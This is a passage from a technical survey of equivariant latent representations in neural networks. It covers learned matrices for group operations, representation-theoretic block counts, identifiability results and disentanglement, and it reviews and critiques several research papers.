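$$\ell(D(E(x)), x) + \lambda_t\,\ell(D(\rho(g)E(x)), gx) + \lambda_e\lVert \rho(g)E(x) - E(gx)\rVert^2 + \lambda_a L_{\text{rel}},$$

where $\ell$ measures reconstruction error and the $\lambda$s are weights. The second term would be large for identity matrices, because decoding an unchanged code gives $x$ instead of $gx$. Ali and colleagues add a further penalty for inverses, which for $C_2$ is the difference between $M$ and $M^{-1}$. It is redundant once $M^2 = I$, but they found that it improved training.

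The method requires a specified group and pairs of images from before and after a known operation. Only the matrix for $e$ is fixed in advance, as the identity. The operation need not be geometric, and in one experiment it swapped the typeface of a digit. Over five runs with codes of eight numbers, the relation penalty ended between $2 \times 10^{-10}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, and the equivariance loss between $9 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$. The matrices satisfied their algebraic rule almost perfectly but matched the change of typeface less closely.

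For $D_3$ acting on handwritten digits, with codes of 18 numbers, the penalty ranged from $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $0.075$. The penalty is an average over 324 matrix entries, only 18 of which are nonzero in the identity matrix, so even a matrix of zeros in place of $M_r^3$ would give a penalty of only 0.056. At least one of the five runs, with a penalty of 0.075, therefore violated the relations badly. In most runs for these groups, the learned matrices were close to multiples of the regular representation, in which a finite group permutes its own elements.

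A continuous group has no finite set of generators, but a loss can compare products for pairs of operations drawn from the data. Ushida, Komatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Inter-Object Relationships via Group Homomorphism*, do this with unlabelled videos. Their network divides each frame into objects and estimates the transformation $g$ that takes an object from one frame to the next. A further network $\rho$ maps $g$ to an element $h$ of a smaller group. The latent vector thus describes a movement instead of an image. The loss for composition is

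$$L_{\text{homo}} = \lVert \rho(g_1g_2) - \rho(g_1)\rho(g_2)\rVert^2,$$

and it is zero if $\rho$ maps every transformation to the identity. To prevent this, Ushida and colleagues add a variance term,

$$L_{\text{var}} = \lVert \max(0,\, m - \sigma(h))\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma(h)$ is the spread of $h$ across examples and $m$ is a minimum. The term makes the network record some difference between movements but does not determine which one. A map that records only horizontal movement can satisfy both losses.

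In the experiment, one animated figure chased another. Ushida and colleagues mapped the relative movement of the figures to a single number, with addition as the rule of composition. In their plot, the number is high when the figures move apart, low when they approach and near zero when they move in parallel. This evidence is weak because the paper does not report composition errors, and the separation into objects succeeded only for some random seeds. It is also difficult to interpret the number as showing whether the figures approach or move apart. If the relative movement is a pure shift, the number depends only on the shift, but the same shift to the right brings a figure closer to one on its right and takes it away from one on its left.

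### Fitting a matrix to each pair of images

The methods above learn a fixed rule that assigns a matrix to each operation. If the data do not record the operation, one can instead solve for a matrix from the codes before and after it. A single pair of vectors would not constrain the matrix enough, so Koyama and colleagues arrange the code in several columns that the same matrix must transform. Their unsupervised method uses three consecutive video frames, $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and assumes that the same unknown operation links each frame to the next. Least squares gives the matrix $M$ that best maps $E(x_0)$ to $E(x_1)$. The loss is the error of the prediction for the third frame,

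$$\lVert x_2 - D(M\,E(x_1))\rVert^2.$$

The third frame matters because $M$ could otherwise encode details of the first two frames that have nothing to do with the operation.

Koyama and colleagues describe two variants that use prior knowledge of the group. If the group is known but the operation linking two frames is not, one can restrict the form of $M$, for example to 2-by-2 blocks for a cyclic shift. If the shift is also known, one can fix the matrix in advance as a set of rotations $R(a), R(2a), R(3a)$ and so on, one for each harmonic. Composition and invertibility then hold by construction, and only the encoder and decoder have to be learned. In the unsupervised version, neither property holds by construction. Composition does follow if the match is exact and the codes span the latent space, but they note that no algorithm is guaranteed to find such a solution.

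They tested the method on signals of 128 numbers. Each signal was a sum of seven waves, two of them weak. The time axis was distorted, which turned a simple shift into a nonlinear change. The latent space had room for five frequencies, and the unsupervised model found the five strong ones. Over 100 random choices of frequencies, its rate of missed frequencies was 3.5 per cent and its rate of false ones was 2.2 per cent.

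In a compression test on similar signals, supervision reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about 550. The error was $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with fixed matrices and known shifts, and $0.020$ when the model was given only the form of the blocks. The ordinary discrete Fourier transform, which assumes an undistorted time axis, had an error of 8.1.

Mitchel, Taylor and Sitzmann (2024), in *Neural Isometries*, also solve for a matrix for every pair, but restrict it to isometries, which preserve lengths and angles. Their method needs only pairs of related images, such as neighbouring video frames, and does not assume that the transformations form a group. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ be the two codes, each with several columns, in a learned coordinate system. The method looks for the matrix $\tau$ that minimises

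$$\lVert \tau Z - Z'\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tau^\top\tau = I \;\text{ and }\; \tau\Lambda = \Lambda\tau,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of learned numbers $\lambda_i$. The condition $\tau\Lambda = \Lambda\tau$ means that $\tau_{ij}(\lambda_j - \lambda_i) = 0$ for every entry, so $\tau$ can mix two coordinates only if their $\lambda$s are equal. Equal values define the blocks of the matrix. If all the $\lambda$s are equal, the condition has no effect, so the loss includes a multiplicity term that favours distinct values. The other terms measure the distance between $\tau Z$ and $Z'$ and the error in reconstructing each image from the other.

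In practice, Mitchel and colleagues relax the condition on $\Lambda$, but $\tau$ remains orthogonal by construction, so its inverse is its transpose and applying it repeatedly cannot magnify an error. Nothing requires the matrices from different pairs to compose correctly.

Mitchel and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits distorted by homographies, the changes in perspective that a flat picture undergoes when the camera moves. They trained the autoencoder on distorted pairs, froze the encoder and trained a classifier on undistorted digits. The classifier gives the same output for codes that differ by an orthogonal matrix, so it can recognise distorted digits only if the encoder has turned the distortions into such matrices. For the ordinary autoencoder, however, the classifier's training data included distorted digits.

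| Training of the encoder | Accuracy on distorted digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Neural Isometries, pairs | 92.5 |
| Neural Isometries, triplets | 97.4 |
| Pairs, without the loss on $\tau Z$ and $Z'$ | 77.3 |
| Pairs, without the multiplicity term | 45.3 |
| Neural Fourier Transform, pairs | 41.9 |
| Neural Fourier Transform, triplets | 67.2 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 81.0 |

In triplet training, the matrix fitted to one pair must also work for the next, and this helped both methods. The low score without the multiplicity term shows that preserving lengths is not enough. The comparison puts the Neural Fourier Transform at a disadvantage, because its theory covers compact groups and the group of homographies is not compact. This also limits Neural Isometries, because by a standard theorem the group of all homographies has no finite-dimensional orthogonal representations except trivial ones. Exact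 operators must compose as the homographies do, so orthogonal matrices can match all homographies exactly only if the homographies leave the codes unchanged. The high accuracy is evidence that the matrices approximate the tested distortions well enough to be useful.

### When no operation is named

Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery*, train without a named group, action signals or pairs of transformed examples. Their model learns one or more square matrices $L_i$ and samples random weights $w_i$ to produce latent operators

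$$\exp\Big(\sum_i w_iL_i\Big).$$

A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the original codes from the transformed ones. The autoencoder and the matrices $L_i$ are trained to make the two indistinguishable, while a reconstruction loss keeps the decoder accurate. The method thus searches for operations that leave the distribution of the data unchanged. The operations are invertible by construction. With a single matrix $L$, composition also holds by construction because the weights add, but the connection between the operations and the data must be learned.

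Two failures occurred in training. The codes tended to collapse onto a line, and some matrices then act as the identity. For example, if both coordinates of every code are equal, the matrix

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends every code to zero, so $\exp(wL)$ leaves the codes unchanged for every $w$. Yang and colleagues counter this with an orthogonal last layer in the encoder. Codes can also lie on a circle whose centre is not the origin, which rotations about the origin do not preserve. Subtracting the mean from each batch of codes corrects this.

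Yang and colleagues applied the method to physical systems that change over time. They used pairs of consecutive states as data, so a discovered operation had to preserve the way one state leads to the next. For a simulated chemical reaction on a grid of 100 by 100 points, with codes of two numbers, the model learned

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.06 & -3.07 \\ 3.05 & -0.04 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is close to a multiple of the matrix that generates plane rotations. The comparison was with LieGAN, an earlier method that looks for matrices acting directly on the measured variables. For populations of predators and prey, the equivariance error fell from 0.084 to 0.030. For a pendulum, it fell only from 0.0063 to 0.0040.

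Finding a symmetry in this way is easier than matching an operation named in advance. If a system follows fixed laws, moving every state forward by the same amount of time maps trajectories to trajectories. When the states circulate around a closed loop, a suitable code turns this time shift into a rotation. The rotation found for the chemical reaction may be only such a time shift. In another experiment, on predators and prey, Yang and colleagues let the model learn two matrices, one of which moved each state along its own trajectory. Data without a time order constrain the result even less. For instance, if the codes have a standard Gaussian distribution, every rotation of the latent space preserves that distribution, whatever the rotation does to the decoded images.

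### From latent matrices back to operations on data

Matrices that compose in latent space do not always give operations that compose on the data. The natural way to apply $g$ to an image is to encode it, apply the matrix and decode the result:

$$g \cdot x = D(\rho(g)E(x)).$$

Applying $g$ and then $h$ gives

$$h \cdot (g \cdot x) = D\big(\rho(h)\,E(D(\rho(g)E(x)))\big).$$

This equals $D(\rho(h)\rho(g)E(x))$, and hence $(hg)\cdot x$, if encoding the decoded image returns the code $\rho(g)E(x)$. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, prove that the operations on the data form a group action under these conditions:

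- The decoder recovers every data point from its code, so $D(E(x)) = x$.
- Decoding and re-encoding the code of a data point returns that code, so $E(D(z)) = z$.
- The latent operators form a group action on the codes of data points, and never move one of them outside this set.

Perfect reconstruction implies the re-encoding condition for codes of data points, since $E(D(E(x))) = E(x)$. Yang and colleagues accordingly omit the condition from an earlier version of the result. But the condition can fail when a latent operator maps a code to a vector that is not the code of any data point. Suppose that each data point is a number $x$, with $E(x) = (x, 0)$ and $D(u, v) = u$. Reconstruction is perfect, and the rotation matrices satisfy $R(90)R(90) = R(180)$. But $R(90)$ maps $(x, 0)$ to $(0, x)$, which decodes to 0. Applying a quarter turn to the data point twice, with decoding and re-encoding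 in between, therefore gives 0, while a single half turn gives $-x$.

One can avoid the problem by staying in latent space and decoding only at the end, as Keurti and colleagues do in their 128-step predictions. This also preserves details that an image does not show, such as the strokes behind the block in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Re-encoding is necessary when another program needs the transformed images and may transform them again.

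Liu and colleagues need such operations for robots, because if a scene with a drawer rotates, the command that opens the drawer must rotate as well. Their method, MIRROR, specifies the group in advance as plane rotations and represents them with fixed latent matrices that compose by construction. It learns encoders and decoders for images and commands from recorded transitions, each consisting of an image, a command, the next image and a reward. The data do not include which rotation links two scenes. As in the method of Yang and colleagues, a discriminator compares original with transformed data. Three further losses penalise operations that, after decoding, violate the rules for the identity, composition and inverses, and a final loss discourages operations that change nothing.

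The losses for the identity and inverses cannot replace the one for composition. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a rotation by $\theta$ adds $\sin\theta$ to a number. A rotation by zero changes nothing, and a rotation by $-\theta$ undoes a rotation by $\theta$. But two quarter turns add 2, while a half turn adds 0, so the composition rule fails. The rules for composition and the identity together do imply the rule for inverses.

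MIRROR's composition error averaged 0.72 across four simulated tasks with three training runs each. An adapted version of Yang and colleagues' method, which penalised violations of the identity rule but not the other two, averaged 1.84. Both models' latent matrices composed exactly, so these errors came from encoding and decoding. Removing the composition loss from MIRROR raised its error to 1.13. Removing the discriminator instead, with all three rules still in the loss, raised it to 3.39.

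Specifying the group did not determine how its operations changed the images. When Liu and colleagues applied latent rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees to a scene with a drawer, the decoded scenes and commands changed together, but they note that the decoded changes need not be rotations by those angles. The discriminator checks only whether transformed transitions resemble recorded ones. Matching each latent rotation to a physical rotation by the same angle would require data on how far the scene has turned.

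## Which matrices a network learns, and how far the data determine them

Several sets of matrices combine in the same way as quarter turns, so a network that learns its own latent operators could learn any of them. Representation theory limits the possibilities, because every representation of $C_4$, the group of quarter turns, by real matrices consists of copies of three small blocks. One can work out from a learned matrix which blocks it contains. The choice of coordinates remains open, and so does whether a single number in a latent code means anything.

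### The blocks of a quarter turn

The regular representation describes how a finite group permutes its own elements. Following each element of $C_4$ with a quarter turn takes $e$ to $r$, $r$ to $r^2$, $r^2$ to $r^3$ and $r^3$ back to $e$. If we attach the numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to the four elements, the quarter turn moves each number one place along:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix} a\\b\\c\\d \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} d\\a\\b\\c \end{pmatrix}.$$

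Each ring of four pixels in an image moves in this way, so the 784-by-784 pixel shuffle consists of 196 copies of $P$.

Some combinations of the four numbers behave more simply than the numbers themselves. The sum $a+b+c+d$ stays the same, and the alternating sum $a-b+c-d$ changes sign. The pair $(a-c,\; b-d)$ becomes $(d-b,\; a-c)$, which is the original pair multiplied by $R(90)$. If we use these combinations as coordinates, $P$ becomes

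$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&-1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&-1\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The blocks $1$, $-1$ and $R(90)$ are irreducible representations of $C_4$, which means they do not split into smaller independent blocks. $R(90)$ does not split because a quarter turn moves every line through the origin to a different line.

The block $R(90)$ splits further if complex numbers are allowed. An eigenvalue of $P$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Pv = \lambda v$. Since $P^4 = I$, every eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda^4 = 1$, so the only possible values are $1$, $i$, $-1$ and $-i$. Each occurs once, with eigenvector $(1, \lambda^{-1}, \lambda^{-2}, \lambda^{-3})$. In a real matrix, $i$ and $-i$ always occur together, and here they are the two eigenvalues of $R(90)$.

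Bökman, Edstedt and colleagues (2023), in *Steerers*, use the standard theorem that every group representation of $C_4$ takes this form in suitable coordinates, with any number of copies of each block. They study keypoint descriptors, which are latent codes for the surroundings of a point in a photograph. They suggest that the block $1$ could describe blobs and crosses, which look the same after a quarter turn, and that $-1$ could describe lines, which look the same only after a half turn. $R(90)$ could describe features such as corners, which look different after every turn. For the group of all plane rotations, the possible blocks are $1$ and $R(ja)$, where the whole number $j$ is the frequency.

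### Reading the blocks of a learned matrix

Changing coordinates by an invertible matrix $T$ replaces $M$ with $TMT^{-1}$ but keeps its eigenvalues, because if $Mv = \lambda v$, then $(TMT^{-1})(Tv) = \lambda(Tv)$. One can therefore identify the blocks of a learned quarter turn by computing its eigenvalues, assigning each to the nearest of $1$, $i$, $-1$ and $-i$, and counting how many are assigned to each value. A 16-by-16 matrix with four eigenvalues near each value contains four copies of the regular representation.

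For groups with several generators, the eigenvalues of one matrix are not enough. $D_3$, the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle, has three irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns 1 to everything, the sign representation assigns 1 to turns and $-1$ to flips, and the standard one consists of the 2-by-2 matrices that move the triangle. An eigenvalue of 1 for the turn $r$ could therefore belong to a trivial block or a sign block. One can distinguish them by the character, which lists the trace of the matrix for each group element, that is, the sum of its diagonal entries:

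| | Identity | Each of two turns | Each of three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Standard | 2 | −1 | 0 |

If $\chi(g)$ is the trace of the learned matrix for $g$, and $\chi_i(g)$ is the trace in an irreducible representation from the table, the number of copies of that representation is

$$m_i = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} \chi_i(g)\,\chi(g),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of elements in the group. In the regular representation of $D_3$, the identity has trace 6 and every other element has trace 0, because it leaves no group element in place. The formula gives one trivial block, one sign block and two standard blocks. For matrices that only approximately form a group representation, it can give fractions.

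### When the regular representation has to appear

Suppose that an encoder is exactly equivariant and that the codes of an image's transformed versions are linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The operator for $g$ takes the code of $hx$ to the code of $ghx$. It permutes the codes just as $g$ permutes the group, so it acts on the space they span as the regular representation. Ali and colleagues extend this argument to approximate equivariance. Their theorem has four premises:

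- The group $G$ is finite, and the latent code has at least $|G|$ numbers.
- The $|G|$ transformed versions of the image $x$ are all different.
- The latent operators $\rho(g)$ form a group representation, and $\rho(g)E(y)$ is always within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $E(gy)$.
- The encoded orbit has full rank, meaning that the $|G|$ codes are linearly independent.

The smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how far the codes are from being dependent. It is the length of the shortest vector one can make by adding up the codes with weights whose squares sum to 1. Let $V$ be the space that the codes span. The theorem states that $V$ carries an exact copy $\tilde\rho$ of the regular representation with

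$$\lVert \rho(g) - \tilde\rho(g)\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_{\min}}\sqrt{|G|},$$

where the left side is the greatest distance between the results of applying the two operators to a vector of length 1 in $V$.

To prove the bound, let $\tilde\rho(g)$ be the operator that permutes the codes exactly. The two operators differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on each code. Any unit vector in $V$ is a weighted sum of the codes whose weights have absolute values summing to at most $\sqrt{|G|}/\sigma_{\min}$. Multiplying this by $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

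The full-rank premise excludes some useful codes. Suppose the operator $M$ for a quarter turn consists of eight copies of $R(90)$. A half turn then multiplies every code by $-1$, so the four codes of an orbit have the form $z, Mz, -z, -Mz$ and span only two dimensions. An encoder with this operator can be exactly equivariant and distinguish all four orientations, even though its latent space does not contain the regular representation. Bökman and colleagues trained 256-dimensional descriptors for operators of this kind.

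Ali and colleagues argue in a second theorem that full rank is the normal case. They assume that the encoder and the loss are analytic, which roughly means that power series describe them locally, and that gradient descent starts from random parameters. Then either the codes of the orbit are dependent for every setting of the parameters, or they are independent with probability 1 after any finite number of steps. Dependence requires certain determinants to be zero. These determinants are analytic functions of the parameters, and an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. Gradient descent from a random start has probability 0 of landing on such a set.

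But independent codes can be nearly dependent. If an encoder matches the eight copies of $R(90)$ to within $\varepsilon$, the codes of an image and its half-turned version add up to a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$. This makes $\sigma_{\min}$ at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is at least $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8. Since the identity and a half turn differ by only 2, a bound this large barely constrains the operators. The two theorems therefore show that an encoder has operators close to the regular representation when its error is small compared with $\sigma_{\min}$. They don't show this for every approximately equivariant encoder, though Ali and colleagues come close to saying so in their summary.

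### Block counts after training

Ali and colleagues also let networks learn the matrices, using the penalties on the group's relations described earlier. When $C_2$ swapped the typeface of a digit and the code had eight numbers, three of five runs ended with four eigenvalues near $1$ and four near $-1$, which correspond to four copies of the regular representation of $C_2$. The other two runs had five near $1$ and three near $-1$, which correspond to three copies plus two trivial blocks.

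For $D_3$ and codes of 18 numbers, three copies of the regular representation would give 3 trivial, 3 sign and 6 standard blocks. The five runs gave 2.91 to 3.10 trivial blocks, 2.97 to 3.15 sign blocks and 5.70 to 6.02 standard blocks, with equivariance losses from 0.002 to 0.027. But near-whole counts are weak evidence that the matrices combine correctly, because the run that violated the relations most, with a penalty of 0.075, had counts of 2.91, 2.99 and 6.02.

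The experiment with $C_4$ used a classifier of small colour photographs instead of an autoencoder, and the code was the 16 numbers before its final layer. In three of five runs, the eigenvalues $1$, $-1$, $i$ and $-i$ each occurred four times, with an equivariance loss of about 0.002. Another run had three eigenvalues near $1$, five near $-1$ and four near each of $i$ and $-i$. The last had three near each of $1$ and $-1$, and five near each of $i$ and $-i$. The relation penalty was between $7 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ in all five runs. The result is surprising at first because turning a photograph does not change its class, so an invariant code with identity matrices would have satisfied every term of the loss.

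Ali and colleagues conclude that networks prefer the regular representation, but the initialisation could also explain their result. Their matrices began with random, normally distributed entries, so the eigenvalues were scattered around zero with no strong preference for any direction in the complex plane. If the penalty then pulls each eigenvalue to the nearest permitted value, each permitted value ends up with roughly the same number of eigenvalues, whatever the data. When they repeated the typeface experiment starting from a random matrix plus the identity, the trivial block was over-represented, with, for example, six eigenvalues near $1$ and two near $-1$. This is compatible with their theorems, which allow extra blocks, but it counts against a general preference for the regular representation. However, the eigenvalues of the turn in $D_3$ began unevenly distributed among the three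 permitted values and ended evenly distributed, which supports their view.

Bökman and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained a descriptor and its rotation operator together. The initial eigenvalues strongly influenced the final ones and affected performance. On upright photographs, a score for recovering the relative position of two cameras was 47 out of 100 after an ordinary random start and 50 after a start with a wide range of frequencies. Some eigenvalues also shrank instead of settling at permitted values. Discarding their directions did not harm matching, so those directions carried little information. A block count should therefore be based on each eigenvalue's size as well as its direction.

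Ali and colleagues also report that the number of copies equals the number of linearly independent orbits. This agreement does not test their theory, because they compute each orbit by applying the learned matrices to one code rather than by encoding transformed images. For $C_2$, every full-rank orbit computed this way spans one direction with eigenvalue $1$ and one with eigenvalue $-1$, so a matrix with three eigenvalues of $-1$ cannot produce more than three independent orbits.

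### Rotation in a code trained to ignore it

If independent codes are the normal case, training for invariance should shrink the differences between the codes of an image's rotated versions without removing them. Ali and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using codes of 64 numbers and a penalty on the distance between $E(x)$ and $E(gx)$. For each digit, they subtracted the mean code of its four rotated versions from each of the four codes, which removes whatever is invariant and leaves only what changes with rotation. A linear probe trained on these differences identified the rotation of new digits with 60.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over five runs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

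The differences contain a signal that is partly consistent across digits. This is evidence that one can read the rotation from the code, given all four versions of the digit, but it does not show that a single matrix maps each version to the next. Ali and colleagues also fitted a separate probe to each digit, and these probes were always correct. Linear independence alone guarantees this result, since a linear map can send four independent vectors to any four labels. Ali and colleagues interpret the gap between 100 and 60.6 per cent as a sign that the regular representation is present for every digit but oriented differently in each.

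### Fixing the matrices in advance

A practical way to test the regular representation is to impose it and see whether the network performs better. Ali and colleagues filled the latent code with as many copies of this representation as would fit and used trivial blocks for any remaining coordinates. They used the loss to train the encoder to match these matrices, which were fixed and so added no parameters to the network. They compared the regular representation with the trivial one, which requires invariance, and with a "defining" representation, which permutes the corners of a square or a cube.

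One task was to identify two handwritten digits in an image, each transformed by its own symmetry of the square ($D_4$). The other three tasks used three-dimensional medical images and the 24 rotations of a cube. They were to classify lung nodules as benign or malignant, synapses as excitatory or inhibitory, and organs into eleven types. The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over three runs.

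| Fixed latent matrices | Digit pairs | Nodule | Synapse | Organ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 87.3 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| None, rotated training data | – | 87.9 | 76.1 | 63.2 |
| Trivial | 81.9 | 86.7 | 74.3 | 57.1 |
| Defining | 83.8 | 83.7 | 75.6 | 56.0 |
| Regular | 86.8 | 88.7 | 77.0 | 64.2 |

The regular representation did better than the other fixed matrices on every task. On the medical images, though, it gained only about one percentage point over a network trained on rotated data. On the organ images, it was almost 28 points worse than the plain network. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the importance of a standard orientation in that task, whose classes include left and right kidneys. Training on rotated data without any fixed matrices hurt performance slightly more, so the drop probably came from the choice of symmetry rather than the choice of blocks.

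They also tried an autoencoder for distorted three-dimensional shapes, using the symmetries of an octahedron as the group. A classifier built on the encoder reached 90.5 per cent, compared with 90.3 for Neural Isometries, 83.2 for the Neural Fourier Transform and 69.4 for an autoencoder that was only trained on transformed shapes.

Results from Bökman and colleagues' descriptors independently support using several kinds of block. With a fixed matrix for quarter turns, the descriptors scored 50 on both upright and rotated photographs when the matrix had equal numbers of the four eigenvalues. With the identity matrix, they scored 48 on upright photographs and 47 on rotated ones.

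### Changing the coordinates

The blocks do not determine the matrices, because applying any invertible matrix $T$ to the codes turns every operator $\rho(g)$ into $T\rho(g)T^{-1}$, which contains the same blocks.

Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025), in *Equivariance by Contrast*, prove that under suitable conditions the data determine the codes and operators up to an invertible linear map. They train an encoder, without a decoder, on sets of before-and-after pairs that share the same unknown operation. Least squares fits a matrix to the codes of most of the pairs in a set, and the encoder learns codes for which applying this matrix to another example identifies its correct partner among many wrong ones. Suppose that the data come from hidden vectors $s$ on which the group of operations acts by matrices $R(g)$, that the examples are varied enough, and that training finds a perfect solution.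 Then there is an invertible matrix $L$ such that an example with hidden vector $s$ has code $Ls$, and the fitted operators are $LR(g)L^{-1}$.

In tests on artificial data with known hidden vectors, Schmidt and colleagues first fitted the matrix that best undid $L$. The corrected codes accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the hidden vectors, both for rotations in three dimensions and for two larger groups. Without that correction, each number in the code could mix all the hidden coordinates.

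### Maps that leave the operators alone

Fixing the matrices in advance, as Jin and colleagues did with $R(a)$, removes much of this freedom. A change of coordinates $T$ is then possible only if $T\rho(g)T^{-1} = \rho(g)$ for every $g$, which means that $T$ commutes with every operator. Such a $T$ changes the codes but not the operators. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) defines the space of all linear maps that commute with the operators, which are the equivariant linear maps from the latent space to itself.

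For a quarter turn of the plane, we can find them by direct calculation:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} p&q\\ s&t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad TR(90) = \begin{pmatrix} q&-p\\ t&-s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R(90)T = \begin{pmatrix} -s&-t\\ p&q \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two products are equal exactly when $t = p$ and $q = -s$. Since $T$ must be invertible, this means $T = cR(b)$ for some angle $b$ and scale $c > 0$. Every such $T$ also commutes with all other plane rotations. If one encoder maps an object at angle $\theta$ to $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, another can map it to $c(\cos(\theta+b), \sin(\theta+b))$ and use the same operators $R(a)$. The operators therefore do not determine which code means "upright".

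Repeated blocks allow more commuting maps, because a commuting map can mix copies of the same block. With four copies of the regular representation of $C_4$ in a code of 16 numbers, the commuting matrices form a 64-dimensional space, compared with 256 dimensions for all 16-by-16 matrices. More copies can store more information about an image, but they also make each copy less well defined.

A nonlinear encoder and decoder can also absorb nonlinear commuting maps. The swirl described earlier, which turns each circle about the origin by an angle that depends on its radius, commutes with every rotation. If 4s lie on one circle and 7s on another, a swirl can move the zero angle for 4s without moving it for 7s, and $R(a)$ remains an exact operator for both. A linear probe for absolute orientation could then fail even though the latent operators are exact. Ali and colleagues suggest that the regular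 representation could be oriented differently for each digit, and a swirl is one way this could happen.

### What known operations determine

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, prove that commuting maps are the only remaining freedom when the latent operations are known. A "mechanism" in their paper is a function $m$ that takes the hidden state of a system to its next state, and it need not be linear or belong to a group. Let $E^*$ be the true encoder, which recovers the hidden state from an observation, and let $D^*$ be its inverse. Each observation $x$ then leads to $D^*(m(E^*(x)))$. A learned encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, also exact inverses of each other, must predict the same next observation for every $x$:

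$$D \circ m \circ E = D^* \circ m \circ E^*.$$

Applying $E$ after both sides and $D^*$ before them gives

$$m \circ (E \circ D^*) = (E \circ D^*) \circ m.$$

The map $a = E \circ D^*$, which turns true states into learned codes, therefore commutes with $m$. Conversely, any invertible map that commutes with $m$ gives another perfect solution. If the data involve several known mechanisms, the codes match the true states up to a map that commutes with all of them, called a shared equivariance. An ordinary autoencoder corresponds to the mechanism that changes nothing. Every map commutes with that mechanism, so reconstruction alone determines very little about the codes.

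A second kind of operation can remove the freedom entirely. Suppose the states fill a plane, and the known mechanisms include all rotations about the origin and a shift of one unit to the right. Combining them gives one-unit shifts in every direction, and combining those gives every possible shift. A map that commutes with all shifts must be a shift. The only shift that commutes with the rotations has length zero, so the learned code equals the true state. Ahuja and colleagues prove a related result for mechanisms of the form $z \mapsto Mz + b$. If $M$ and enough different values of $b$ are known, and some technical conditions hold, the codes are correct up to a fixed offset.

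If we know only a class of possible mechanisms, the data determine the code less fully, because a different code may fit equally well with another mechanism from the class. Let $F$ be a reflection of the plane. Then $FR(a)F^{-1} = R(-a)$, so a code with its orientation reversed fits the data equally well if the class allows $R(-a)$ in place of $R(a)$. Unlabelled rotations therefore determine neither the zero angle nor the direction of turning. For $z \mapsto Mz + b$ with unknown $M$ and $b$, Ahuja and colleagues find that the data determine the codes only up to an invertible matrix and an offset. With a class as flexible as all neural networks, a change in the mechanism can easily compensate for a change in the code.

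The theorem requires observed transitions from every state and an invertible autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that perfect reconstruction is a strong assumption, and they do not propose a particular loss for finding such an encoder.

### When a single coordinate has a meaning

Equivariance supports interpreting a single coordinate only when it belongs to a one-dimensional block that occurs once. A commuting matrix can then rescale the coordinate or flip its sign but cannot mix it with anything else. For example, in a code for $C_4$ with a single $-1$ block, the component along one direction changes sign with every quarter turn and might distinguish horizontal from vertical lines. That direction need not lie along one of the code's own coordinate axes, so one may have to find it from the eigenvectors of the learned matrix.

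In a rotation block, neither coordinate has a meaning of its own. Changing the first number of $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ alters only the length of the code at $(1, 0)$, but turns it at $(0, 1)$. Varying one coordinate could therefore change the decoded image in different ways for two orientations of the same object. When a block occurs several times, only the space that the copies span together is well defined. For the trivial blocks of $C_4$, averaging $I$, $M$, $M^2$ and $M^3$, where $M$ is the quarter turn, gives this space. Bökman and colleagues used this average to extract the invariant part of their descriptors. Matching on the invariant part did not work very well, probably because it typically makes up only a quarter of the descriptor space.

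Something other than the group, such as a penalty that favours codes with few active numbers, can single out particular coordinates. An interpretation of one coordinate then depends on that penalty, and evidence of equivariance adds little support for it. In a rotation block, the angle between the codes of two versions of the same object is safer to interpret. Both codes lie on the same circle, so every map that commutes with the rotations, including the swirl, preserves this angle.

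## Disentanglement as separate latent blocks for separate transformations

An object in a picture can move, turn or change colour, each without the others. A latent code is disentangled if it has a separate part for each kind of change. The older formal definition of this idea requires the numbers in the code to be statistically independent, and the newer one requires blocks that respond to separate groups of operations.

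### From independent numbers to independent groups

The older approach assumes that a few independent factors, such as an object's position, size and colour, take random values, which then determine the image. A disentangled code has one number for each factor, so changing one factor changes only one number. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) studied six methods that seek such a code by modifying the loss of a variational autoencoder. For example, β-VAE puts an adjustable weight on the KL divergence, and FactorVAE penalises total correlation, which measures how strongly the latent coordinates depend on one another.

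Independence concerns how often different combinations of values occur. It does not determine what happens to the code when an operation changes the image. Higgins and colleagues therefore start from the operations. Suppose that every operation in $G$ is a pair $(g_1, g_2)$, with $g_1$ from a group $G_1$ and $g_2$ from a group $G_2$, and that the two parts combine separately:

$$(g_1, g_2)(h_1, h_2) = (g_1h_1,\; g_2h_2).$$

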